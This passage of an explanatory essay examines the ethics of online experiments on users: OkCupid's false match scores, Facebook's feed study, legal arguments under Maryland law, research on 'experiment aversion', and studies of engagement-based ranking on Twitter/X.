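The first reader to comment on Rudder's post, who had run psychology experiments, regarded the tests with hidden photos and text as ordinary A/B tests, but wrote of the false scores, "You're just lying to people." OkCupid did not ask for specific consent to any of the three tests, so a complaint about consent applies to all of them, but only the false scores also involved deception.

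OkCupid's false match percentages misstated how two people's answers compared. Removing photos did not give users false information about anyone, and users could see that the photos were gone. Facebook's filtering was harder to notice, but *The problem with OKCupid is the problem with the social web* points out that Facebook never guaranteed to deliver every post to every reader. Wade notes that OkCupid users could also read the profile and the answers for themselves, so a careful reader might have doubted a false 90%. But people use the score to save themselves that work, and OkCupid had encouraged them to rely on it.

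A study can also deceive people who have consented to it. If OkCupid had asked for volunteers for a month in which some scores would be wrong, the volunteers would still have seen false numbers, but they would have accepted that risk and could have treated a 90% match with caution. Agreeing to a general clause in the user agreement that permits testing is much weaker consent, because most people would take it as permission to try out different versions of an honest service.

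The Laboratorium (2015), a blog by the law professor James Grimmelmann, suggests that many observers of the Facebook study cared less about any added risk to users than about the manipulation itself, as a form of deception and an affront to dignity and autonomy. People who object on those grounds won't be satisfied to hear that a false score led only to a few wasted messages. False scores also create a practical problem that hidden photos don't. Once users know that OkCupid has displayed false scores, they have a reason to doubt all of them, as several people who commented on the post said.

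### What OkCupid told users afterwards

OkCupid, unlike Facebook, debriefed some of its users. According to a footnote to the post, the company gave users the correct percentage when the experiment ended. In the interview, Rudder said that every user who had sent a message under a false score received a notice explaining that a test had misstated their match with a named person and giving the true figure.

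That leaves a gap in the reverse test. Users who saw a false 30% and therefore never wrote had sent no message, so by Rudder's description they would not have been told the truth. They had arguably lost more than users who wrote to someone because of a false 90%. Those users lost a little time and later learned the truth, while users shown a false 30% may have missed a chance to meet someone suitable.

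Rudder argued, among other defences, that every website experiments and that OkCupid's users already saw different numbers whenever it reweighted part of the formula, so the false scores were only the far end of a "continuum". But a company that reweights its formula is still trying to estimate how well two people match, whereas in this experiment OkCupid showed users scores that differed from the ones its formula had produced.

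Rudder's better argument was that people trust OkCupid to find them a partner, so it has to check that its methods work, even if a small group is worse off for everyone's benefit. Without the test, he said, OkCupid might have gone on misleading the four million people who visited each month. This is a good reason to test the algorithm, but it justifies lying to the small group only if no honest test would have worked. OkCupid could probably have tested the algorithm honestly by hiding the scores.

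Rudder readily agreed with interviewer Todd Zwillich that the tests were for the company's good and not the public's. When another interviewer asked whether OkCupid had considered hiring an ethicist to vet its experiments, Rudder replied, "To wring his hands all day for a hundred thousand dollars a year?" (PressThink, *Listener's guide to Christian Rudder explaining why OkCupid experimented with unwitting users*, 2014).

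### The case that the experiments were illegal

The Common Rule didn't bind OkCupid, because it was a private company spending its own money. Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, then law professors at the University of Maryland, thought the company was bound by state law. Maryland's House Bill 917, passed in 2002, extends the Common Rule's requirements to all research on people conducted in the state, whoever funds it. In a letter to Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, they called Facebook and OkCupid "in blatant violation of Maryland law", MediaPost reports.

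They argue that both companies conducted research on human subjects, because both altered what people experienced in order to study their reactions. Such research in Maryland needs informed consent and approval from an ethics board, and neither company had obtained them. According to AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann doesn't count terms of service as consent because users can't opt out of the experiments. The argument also depends on the plausible but not obvious premise that a company based elsewhere conducts research in Maryland when it changes what a Marylander sees.

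Grimmelmann and Henry made a different argument about Facebook to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They contended that a company deceives its customers if it doesn't disclose its research, because "a reasonable consumer would consider" that information material when choosing a service. The FTC generally treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Their argument seems to fit OkCupid even better, because OkCupid made false statements outright. Its own results are evidence that those statements mattered, since users who saw a higher score sent more messages.

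Grimmelmann later developed the case at length in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). He thought the most urgent danger was "IRB laundering", in which an institution bound by the rules avoids review by handing enough of the work to one that isn't. This worry applies to collaborations like the one between Cornell and Facebook, but not to OkCupid, which had no university partner.

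### Would the same reading outlaw ordinary tests?

Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* replied that Grimmelmann's reading of the Maryland law would produce absurd results. The law would then require an ethics board for a blog that rotates headlines to see which attracts more readers, a film studio that surveys an audience after a screening, or a company that asks shoppers whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

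Techdirt reduces Grimmelmann's answer to "but the law is the law". If the statute is clear, that is a proper answer, because legislatures sometimes pass laws that are broader than people like. The examples also differ in strength. As one of Techdirt's readers noted, people in a taste test know they are taking part, and the same is true of a film survey. The headline test is harder to dismiss. A board could waive consent for something so harmless, but somebody would have to apply for the waiver, and large companies run thousands of such tests a year. Grimmelmann seems to recognise the problem in his later proposals, which, according to AcaWiki, would let companies meet the requirement through an internal control that tracks all the research their employees conduct on users.

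Techdirt also objects that neither company sought "generalizable knowledge", which the Common Rule's definition of research requires, because both were trying to improve their own services. Facebook's lawyer had repeatedly called the emotion study "research" in a letter to Grimmelmann, but using that word doesn't make a study meet the legal definition. The regulation doesn't define "generalizable knowledge", so a court could read it narrowly, and would have a reason to, since a broad reading might outlaw headline tests.

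A narrow reading would help OkCupid more than Facebook, whose study appeared in a scientific journal as evidence about human emotion. Rudder's post also drew sweeping lessons about human nature, but OkCupid appears to have designed the test to check its own formula. The Maryland argument is therefore weaker against OkCupid, which lied to its users, than against Facebook, which only filtered their feeds. The case under deceptive-practices law is stronger against OkCupid, because it depends on whether a company misled its customers, not on why it wanted the data.

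Gansler told the Associated Press that his office would review the allegations, but stressed that so far it had received only a letter from a professor (carried by CBS News as *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*). Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Neither Maryland nor the FTC appears to have taken either company to court over the experiments, and no judge seems to have ruled on whether the 2002 law covers a website's tests on its users.

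## Why people object to testing two things they accept

Kohavi and Longbotham suggested that experimenters ask whether the company could launch the change to everyone without a test. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who helped defend Facebook's emotion experiment in *Nature*, builds a general argument on the same idea in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015). Meyer argues that people resist it because of the "A/B illusion", a mistake that makes assigning users at random to two versions look more suspect than giving everyone one of those versions untested.

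### From two acceptable policies to an acceptable test

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company may give version A to everyone, without testing it or asking for consent.
2. It may do the same with version B.
3. In a randomised test, each person gets either A or B. Nobody gets anything the company couldn't have imposed on them anyway, and nobody has less choice than they would have had.
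4. So the company may run the test.

Meyer adds that testing is often better than guessing. In their New York Times op-ed *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris imagine a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. She suspects it would help to tell them how many people their age contribute the maximum. If she writes to everyone and savings rise, the cause may be a growing economy, but she can find out whether the new letter works by sending it to a random half. Asking employees for consent would mean telling them about the two letters, which would probably change what they do and spoil the result.

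Meyer limits this claim in a follow-up blog post (Meyer, *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*). It applies only when the risk is low and the aim is to learn how a practice affects the people subject to it. Researchers may skip consent only if asking for it would ruin the data, not because asking is inconvenient. Meyer also wants people with less stake in a study to review it beforehand, and thinks Facebook and Cornell should have sought review and debriefed users. Meyer therefore accepts oversight but disputes the belief that randomising is wrong in itself.

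The third premise is the least secure, because randomising might wrong people in ways that a single policy does not. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists objections that Stéphane Baele collected from development economics, including that trials treat equal people unequally, often go ahead without consent, and use people as means. Meyer answers the first two in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene, 2018). Meyer argues that unequal treatment is normally a problem only if there is evidence beforehand that one arm is worse, and that losing the choice between arms matters only if people had a right to that choice outside the experiment. Meyer's defence against the third objection covers only tests whose subjects also stand to benefit from the results.

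These replies seem right for the retirement letters, but they don't account for how hard a test is to notice. When a company changes its service for everyone, customers can discuss the change, complain together or leave. Someone in a small test may never find out they are in it, and if they see something odd, they can't tell who else sees it. Debriefing would deal with much of this, though only afterwards, and Meyer and Chabris report that many managers resist it.

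### Badges, posters and an experiment

Public controversies seem to illustrate the illusion. Pearson Education gave some schools a version of its teaching software that displayed encouraging messages and gave others a version without them. Critics condemned the experiment, though apparently nobody had minded the earlier software, which had no such messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that added the messages without testing them might have made the product worse. But people who don't mind a test rarely say so in public, so it is hard to judge general opinion from an outcry.

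*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine domains. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on the back of every doctor's ID badge. Others read that the director put up posters in every room where doctors do the procedure. The rest read that the director would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Everyone rated the decision they had read about from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

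The badge received an average rating of 3.93, the poster 4.35, and the experiment comparing them 2.74. Ratings hardly changed when people also read that the director would later adopt whichever reminder saved more lives. The researchers found smaller gaps in six of seven non-medical domains, including self-driving cars and retirement plans, and no significant gap for basic income. Clinicians at Geisinger, a large American health system, disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

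In another vignette, a doctor prescribes one of two approved blood-pressure drugs, called only "drug A" and "drug B" so that readers had no reason to prefer either. In one version, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and each doctor gives all their patients the same drug. Chance already decides who gets which drug, yet people still rated a deliberate experiment lower. The gap was about 30% smaller than in the original version, so a dislike of randomness could explain only part of it.

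Meyer and colleagues also classified participants' written reasons in four of the studies. Of those who read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy said this, though its patients had no more say. A more common complaint, from 24% of those who read about a test, was that the director or doctor was experimenting on people or treating them like guinea pigs. Of all participants, 9.5% wrote that experts already know, or ought to know, what works. Someone who believes that would find a director who runs a test less competent than one who simply orders posters, because running a test seems like an admission of ignorance.

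### The dispute over the worst arm

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition* (2020). Across six studies, participants rated either a company's policy changes or an experiment that tested them. When people accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected a policy, they rejected the experiment too, though less strongly. Simonsohn gives an example in *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by the Spanish business school Esade. People accept a test of paying staff €5 to go to the gym because they accept the payment, but they object to a test of fining staff who stay away because they object to the fine.

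In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) say they think a statistical problem produced much of the 2019 result. They imagine giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but a random choice between the two is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. A fair test of aversion would therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

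The 2019 figures for retirement plans show how much this can matter. There, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% objected to the test. If objections to the two policies overlapped only by chance, the share of people who objected to at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.194)² ≈ 0.35

or 35%, which leaves little for an aversion to experiments to explain. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since people who dislike one policy tend to dislike the other.

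Each participant in 2019 had rated only one option, so the data didn't show which policy each person liked less. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, and found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings. They then paired the original ratings to match that correlation. The lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so on average the aversion disappeared.

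Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the gap did not disappear in the hospital and blood-pressure scenarios. Applying the same correlation to the first hospital study gives a rough average of 3.6 for the worse policy, still far above the experiment's 2.74. They attribute this gap to the scenarios' wording. Only the director who runs the experiment is described as knowing about both reminders, and that director withholds one from each patient for no stated reason. Likewise, only the doctor who experiments seems unsure how to treat patients, and that doctor might be running an illegal trial.

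Meyer's team objected to calling this reanalysis a correction and described it as an additional exercise that combined new data with old. They then collected the missing ratings by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the test in five scenarios (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*). The middle three columns show average ratings on the five-point scale.

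| Scenario | Average of both policies | Each person's lower-rated policy | Test | Objected to the test but to neither policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reminders | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

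In four of the five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below whichever policy they liked less. Two of those four, genetic testing and retirement plans, were among the seven scenarios that Dietvorst and colleagues had reanalysed. The dessert problem therefore seems to have inflated the 2019 effect, but not to explain all of it. Opinion was also more divided than the averages suggest, since 44% of participants ranked the test as the worst of the three options and 37% ranked it as the best.

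### Replications since 2020

Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven further studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, published in 2023, which recruited people from several Western countries. They found aversion only in the study that copied an original exactly. In the other six, they varied the wording and response options. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered. Participants also had to rate several hospitals on six scales each, and may have stopped paying attention. This is a fair criticism of the null results, but if modest changes to a questionnaire can make the aversion disappear, it is risky to assume that the public generally feels it.

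*Why Do People Condemn and Appreciate Experiments?* (Bas, Ciulli and Vosgerau, 2022) had already proposed an explanation for some of the variation. It reported that people condemn an experiment if they believe a standard of best practice already exists. Participants thought it worse to assign Covid-19 patients at random to one of two approved drugs than to give them all the same drug, whichever it was. When both drugs were experimental and the aim was to find a new treatment, they preferred the experiment to giving everyone the same drug. This fits the comments from 2019 that experts should already know what works.

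Support for experiments also depends on whether researchers ask people for a moral judgement or a preference. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked which way of running it was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose a randomised test over two uniform policies. The rest did not necessarily object to a test, because they only had to name the most appropriate option. Among those asked for a preference instead, 69% wanted a policymaker to run the test and 61% said they would run it themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then gave 500 other people a choice that could determine how the programme treated 200 real households, and 72% of them chose the test, as did 67% of 75 policy experts. Participants had a chance of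 being invited to predict the results for money, which gave them a reason to want good data, but raising that chance from 10% to 90% made little difference.

Together, these studies support a weaker claim than Meyer and colleagues made in 2019. Some people object to a test while accepting both things it compares. In most of Heck and colleagues' scenarios, about a quarter of participants did so. How the average person reacts depends heavily on the scenario and the wording. ODISSEI, a Dutch social science organisation, notes that neither of the original teams used a representative sample, and none of the nine domains studied in 2019 was a social network or a chatbot.

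The surveys also can't show whether the A/B argument is sound. If its premises are true, the test is acceptable even if people object to it, but people may be right to object to a particular test when one of the premises is false.

### Versions that nobody should get

The argument doesn't apply to OkCupid's false match scores, because its second premise is false in that case. A dating site that knowingly showed everyone wrong scores would be cheating its customers. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves cite lying to customers about their matches as a policy that is objectionable on its own.

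Meyer and Chabris defend OkCupid by pointing out that it had been sending people on dates since its launch without knowing whether its algorithm worked, so in that sense every user was already in an uncontrolled experiment. But showing users a score the company believes to be false is different from showing them one it believes but hasn't tested. A defender could add that lying briefly to a few people, and learning something from it, is less bad than lying permanently to everyone. Participants in *Critical condition* judged experiments with bad policies in much this way, but a test can be less bad than an unacceptable policy and still be unacceptable.

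Meyer accepts that some practices are wrong in themselves. If Facebook were adjusting its feed to swing an election, Meyer says, the right response would be to stop it, not to measure how well it worked. OkCupid was evaluating a legitimate practice, its matching algorithm, but it introduced the false scores only for the experiment.

The part of Facebook's experiment that reduced positive posts is a harder case, because the company withheld posts without saying anything false. Simonsohn argues that people would have objected even more if Facebook had given everyone a feed that favoured sad stories. Facebook didn't promote sad posts, but hiding up to 90% of friends' cheerful posts from every user would surely have been unpopular too.

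Meyer replies that nobody knew which feed was worse. Some researchers thought friends' cheerful posts made readers unhappy, some blamed gloomy posts, and others thought the feed had no real effect. If the first group was right, the users who lost positive posts were better off. Facebook was already showing everyone a feed with unknown effects, and Meyer thinks it would have shirked its responsibility to users by ignoring the conflicting evidence.

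This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook knowingly made people sad, but a less convincing defence of giving everyone the experimental treatment. Not knowing whether a change will hurt people can justify testing it cautiously, but not launching an extreme version of it. Meyer told Nautilus, for *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that users saw essentially what they would have seen anyway. That may be true of those who lost a tenth of their positive posts, but not of those who lost nine-tenths, so the A/B argument supports the milder treatment much better.

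### Learning what customers won't notice

A test can also satisfy every premise and still leave customers worse off, because of what the company learns from it. In the handbook chapter, Meyer describes an experiment by Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars Entertainment. Loveman wanted to know whether gamblers could tell a slot machine that keeps 5% of the money they put in from one that keeps 7%. He estimated that noticing the difference would take about 40 hours of play. The casino put both kinds on the floor, and customers used them equally often, so it took 1.4 times as much from the 7% machines. Caesars then set all its machines to 7%, which Meyer says eventually brought in over $300 million in profit.

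If a casino may offer either machine, then according to the A/B argument it may also run this test. People who happened to play the 7% machines during the experiment lost a little more than the others. Most of the cost fell on later customers, because the company had found out how much more it could take without their noticing. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argues that the older theory of how companies exploit consumers' cognitive limits needs updating, since companies now study people closely and increasingly personalise what each person experiences. In response to Meyer and Chabris's op-ed, Calo also objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of people, and that the public can't tell which tests are acceptable unless it is told about them.

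Meyer answers that if a 7% machine is ethical, discovering by experiment that customers will accept it doesn't make it unethical. If it is unethical, people should object to the machine. Learning how to influence people can also benefit them. Riot Games, for example, ran tests on League of Legends players to find out what reduces harassment, and was unusually open about it. Meyer's defence in the op-ed excludes tests designed to extract more money from users. According to the chapter, companies can also learn when customers are most likely to act against their reflective preferences (what they want on consideration) and time their offers accordingly.

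Separating the test from its use works well when someone decides separately what to do with the results. Loveman could have learned that gamblers didn't notice the difference and left the machines at 5%. But a company that automatically launches whichever version brings more people back makes no such decision. If a version won because it sent notifications when people were lonely, the company has started exploiting their loneliness by following its usual procedure. Even a review board that applied the Common Rule might miss this problem, because under that regulation a study's risks should not include the possible long-range effects of applying its findings.

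## Engagement-based ranking on Twitter/X: an audit and an experiment with volunteers

Like automatic launches, engagement-based ranking can lead a company to exploit its users' weaknesses without deciding to, in this case post by post. Social networks commonly use this method, which orders content by the engagement that software predicts it will produce. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, ranks its For You feed this way. It also offers a Following feed of posts from accounts the user has chosen. Researchers have compared the two feeds, and have reordered the feeds of users who agreed to it.

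### How a provoking post wins

In March 2023 Twitter published much of its ranking code and, separately, the formula that combines different kinds of engagement into one score. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the formula. For each post a user might see, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, retweet it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

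Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives Twitter's ranking weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today also gives 13.5 for a reply, and lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, gives the reply weight as 27, so Twitter had apparently just halved it.

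Suppose the software has to order two posts for one user. The first is a friend's holiday photo, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The second is a stranger's claim that people who recline their seats on planes have no manners. She has a 5% chance of liking that one and a 6% chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

- Photo: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235
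- Complaint: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 13.5 = 0.835

The complaint ranks first, although on average she would give the photo nearly twice as many likes and replies (0.21 against 0.11). This can happen without anyone at Twitter wanting to annoy her. An engineer might give replies a high weight because they believe conversations make a network worth visiting, but under the formula an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

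The weights multiply probabilities, so they don't show that Twitter valued one reply as much as 27 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of X's newer code, points out that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The formula also has terms that the example leaves out. Narayanan notes that Twitter gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested", which counts against posts that annoy people.

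Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. By JOPR's reading, the software now predicts about sixty things for each post, a like still counts 0.5, and a reply counts 5. With those weights, the photo scores 0.15 and the complaint 0.325, so the complaint still ranks higher. On likes and replies alone, the complaint would rank lower only if a reply counted for less than three times as much as a like.

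Negative feedback could reverse that order. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. At that weight, the complaint would lose its lead if the user were 0.4 percentage points likelier to press that button for it than for the photo. So whether the formula rewards provocation depends partly on how often annoyed people press the button instead of arguing, which the published weights don't show.

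### Why longer sessions don't settle the matter

A defender of engagement-based ranking can argue that people's actions show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this reasoning to that of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

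Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets value from the items until it has had enough, and after that each further item only costs time. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account how long it is likely to get stuck there. The model has four quantities:

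- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self carry on.

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are

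items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, and a company tests two changes to its feed. One makes the reflective self want more items, and the other makes the items harder to resist.

| Version | Items the reflective self wants | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 4.0 |
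| More worthwhile items | 13 | 0.50 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting items | 10 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |

An A/B test would find that both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. The first leaves the user better off and the second takes away three-quarters of the benefit, but the company can't use session length to tell them apart. If it keeps making the items more tempting, engagement keeps rising until p passes about 0.83. At that point the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this helps explain why some of a service's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

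The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as a reliable guide to what they want. Replacing greedy managers with kind ones therefore wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. Tempting content can still be good for users in the model, because an item can be both harder to resist and more worthwhile. Up to a point, a company helps its users by offering more items like this.

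The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and gives no value to time that only the impulsive self enjoyed. Someone who likes a good argument on a train journey might reject that assumption. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some evidence for it, by comparing recommendations based on what people actually choose with ones based on what they would ideally choose. The results suggest that people enjoy the first kind more, but feel afterwards that their time was less well spent and are less inclined to use the service again. Researchers can find this difference between enjoyment and later judgement only by asking people.

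### Asking 806 users about their own tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The users gave informed consent and installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person. The extension covered the page while it worked so that the person couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

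Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards their political opponents and whether it changed how they felt about those opponents. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. An ethics board at Berkeley had approved the study, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

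The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets chosen by the algorithm also contained more hostility towards the other side (+0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test whether their rankings bring people back and that happy people would return. Instead, readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness.

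The last row of the table shows that, over all tweets, the volunteers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest posts. This doesn't support the simple claim that the algorithm showed people things they didn't want. They liked its choices less only for political tweets, where it also increased anger most. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one, so measuring only time spent would not have revealed the problem.

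The comparison also weakens the argument that users are responsible for the anger they see because they follow angry accounts, since the chronological timeline already reflects whom they follow. The control is imperfect, because over the years an algorithm also influences whom people follow.

Because Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions to single tweets, their figures can't show whether the algorithm made anyone more hostile in the long run. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility two weeks to three months later. But those experiments don't settle the question either, because they couldn't measure how a ranking changes what people write. Milli and colleagues' participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they were asked to assess each tweet, which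 few people do while scrolling.

### Ranking by what users say they want

A network could rank posts by users' stated preferences (what they say they want to see) instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the answers they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of each participant's roughly twenty tweets. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness.

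It also contained fewer tweets by political opponents, which accounted for most of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A network that followed users' wishes might therefore be more pleasant to use but make their politics more one-sided.

The simulation could choose from only twenty tweets, half of which had already been picked for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if the pool held any. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, which greatly reduced such hostility without shifting the selection towards the reader's own side. However, this method adds a judgement about what is good for society to what users said they want.

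Stated preferences are also harder to collect than clicks, because few people answer surveys while they scroll. But Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. So a company may be able to follow its users' wishes without losing income, at least when the changes are small.

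Another approach is to ask people about their values in general. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users control how much weight their feed gave to values such as tradition or caring, and tested these controls in two controlled experiments with 141 and 250 people. Users built feeds that matched their own values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. But someone who sets the controls only once may get a feed that just repeats their own tastes. Ziv Epstein, who worked on a similar tool, acknowledges this risk in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

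### Replies and the values people hold

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines why X's ranking departs from what people care about. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, and used an extension to collect their For You and Following feeds. A language model rated which values each post expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

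Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study the Republican figure was slightly above zero, so the claim that X works against its users' values is much better supported for Democrats.

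Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are to blame. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that clashed with their values (−0.07). If the algorithm counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts like it, the user will reply again, and the gap will widen. This is the mechanism from the worked example, repeated over time.

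The evidence for that loop is thin so far. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded. They had value ratings for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so if the percentage refers to those, they analysed only about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the difference between the parties might arise because X carries more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more willing to argue with posts they dislike.

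Even so, the audit and this study are relevant to the defence that nobody meant to provoke anyone. That defence was fair when engineers first chose the weights, but it gets weaker once a company has good reason to believe that its formula favours posts that make people angry and keeps the formula anyway. The company may still not want the anger, but it has accepted it in order to get the engagement.

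### Reordering the feeds of volunteers

Neither study changed what anyone saw on Twitter. To find out how a ranking affects people, researchers have to alter it, but outsiders don't have access to X's servers. They can instead use a browser extension that intercepts the posts X sends to a user's computer and reorders them before they appear. This requires the user's permission but not X's.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used this method in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. As posts loaded, their software checked them for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude and hostility towards political opponents. For a week, it reordered the feed on X's website so that some volunteers saw more of these posts and others saw fewer. The researchers measured the volunteers' emotions and their affective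 polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party.

Piccardi and colleagues found that the reordering altered affective polarisation. This is stronger causal evidence than the audit could provide, because the researchers changed how much hostility people saw while leaving them on their own accounts, with their own friends and interests. It also partly answers the null results from Facebook and Instagram. Those experiments changed the ranking as a whole, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to one kind of content, which may be why they found an effect.

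The volunteers had agreed to take part and installed the software, so they knew that researchers were studying how they used X. Knowing this doesn't reveal a hypothesis, since researchers can disclose the reordering and its risks without saying which posts they will move. The Belmont commission's conditions for incomplete disclosure permit this.

The X experiment is good evidence that researchers can ask for consent first and still measure how an altered feed affects people's emotions. Defenders of Facebook's feed study, which was run without consent, argued that asking users would have spoiled it. Consent also makes part of the work easier, because researchers can ask volunteers how they feel instead of counting words in their posts.

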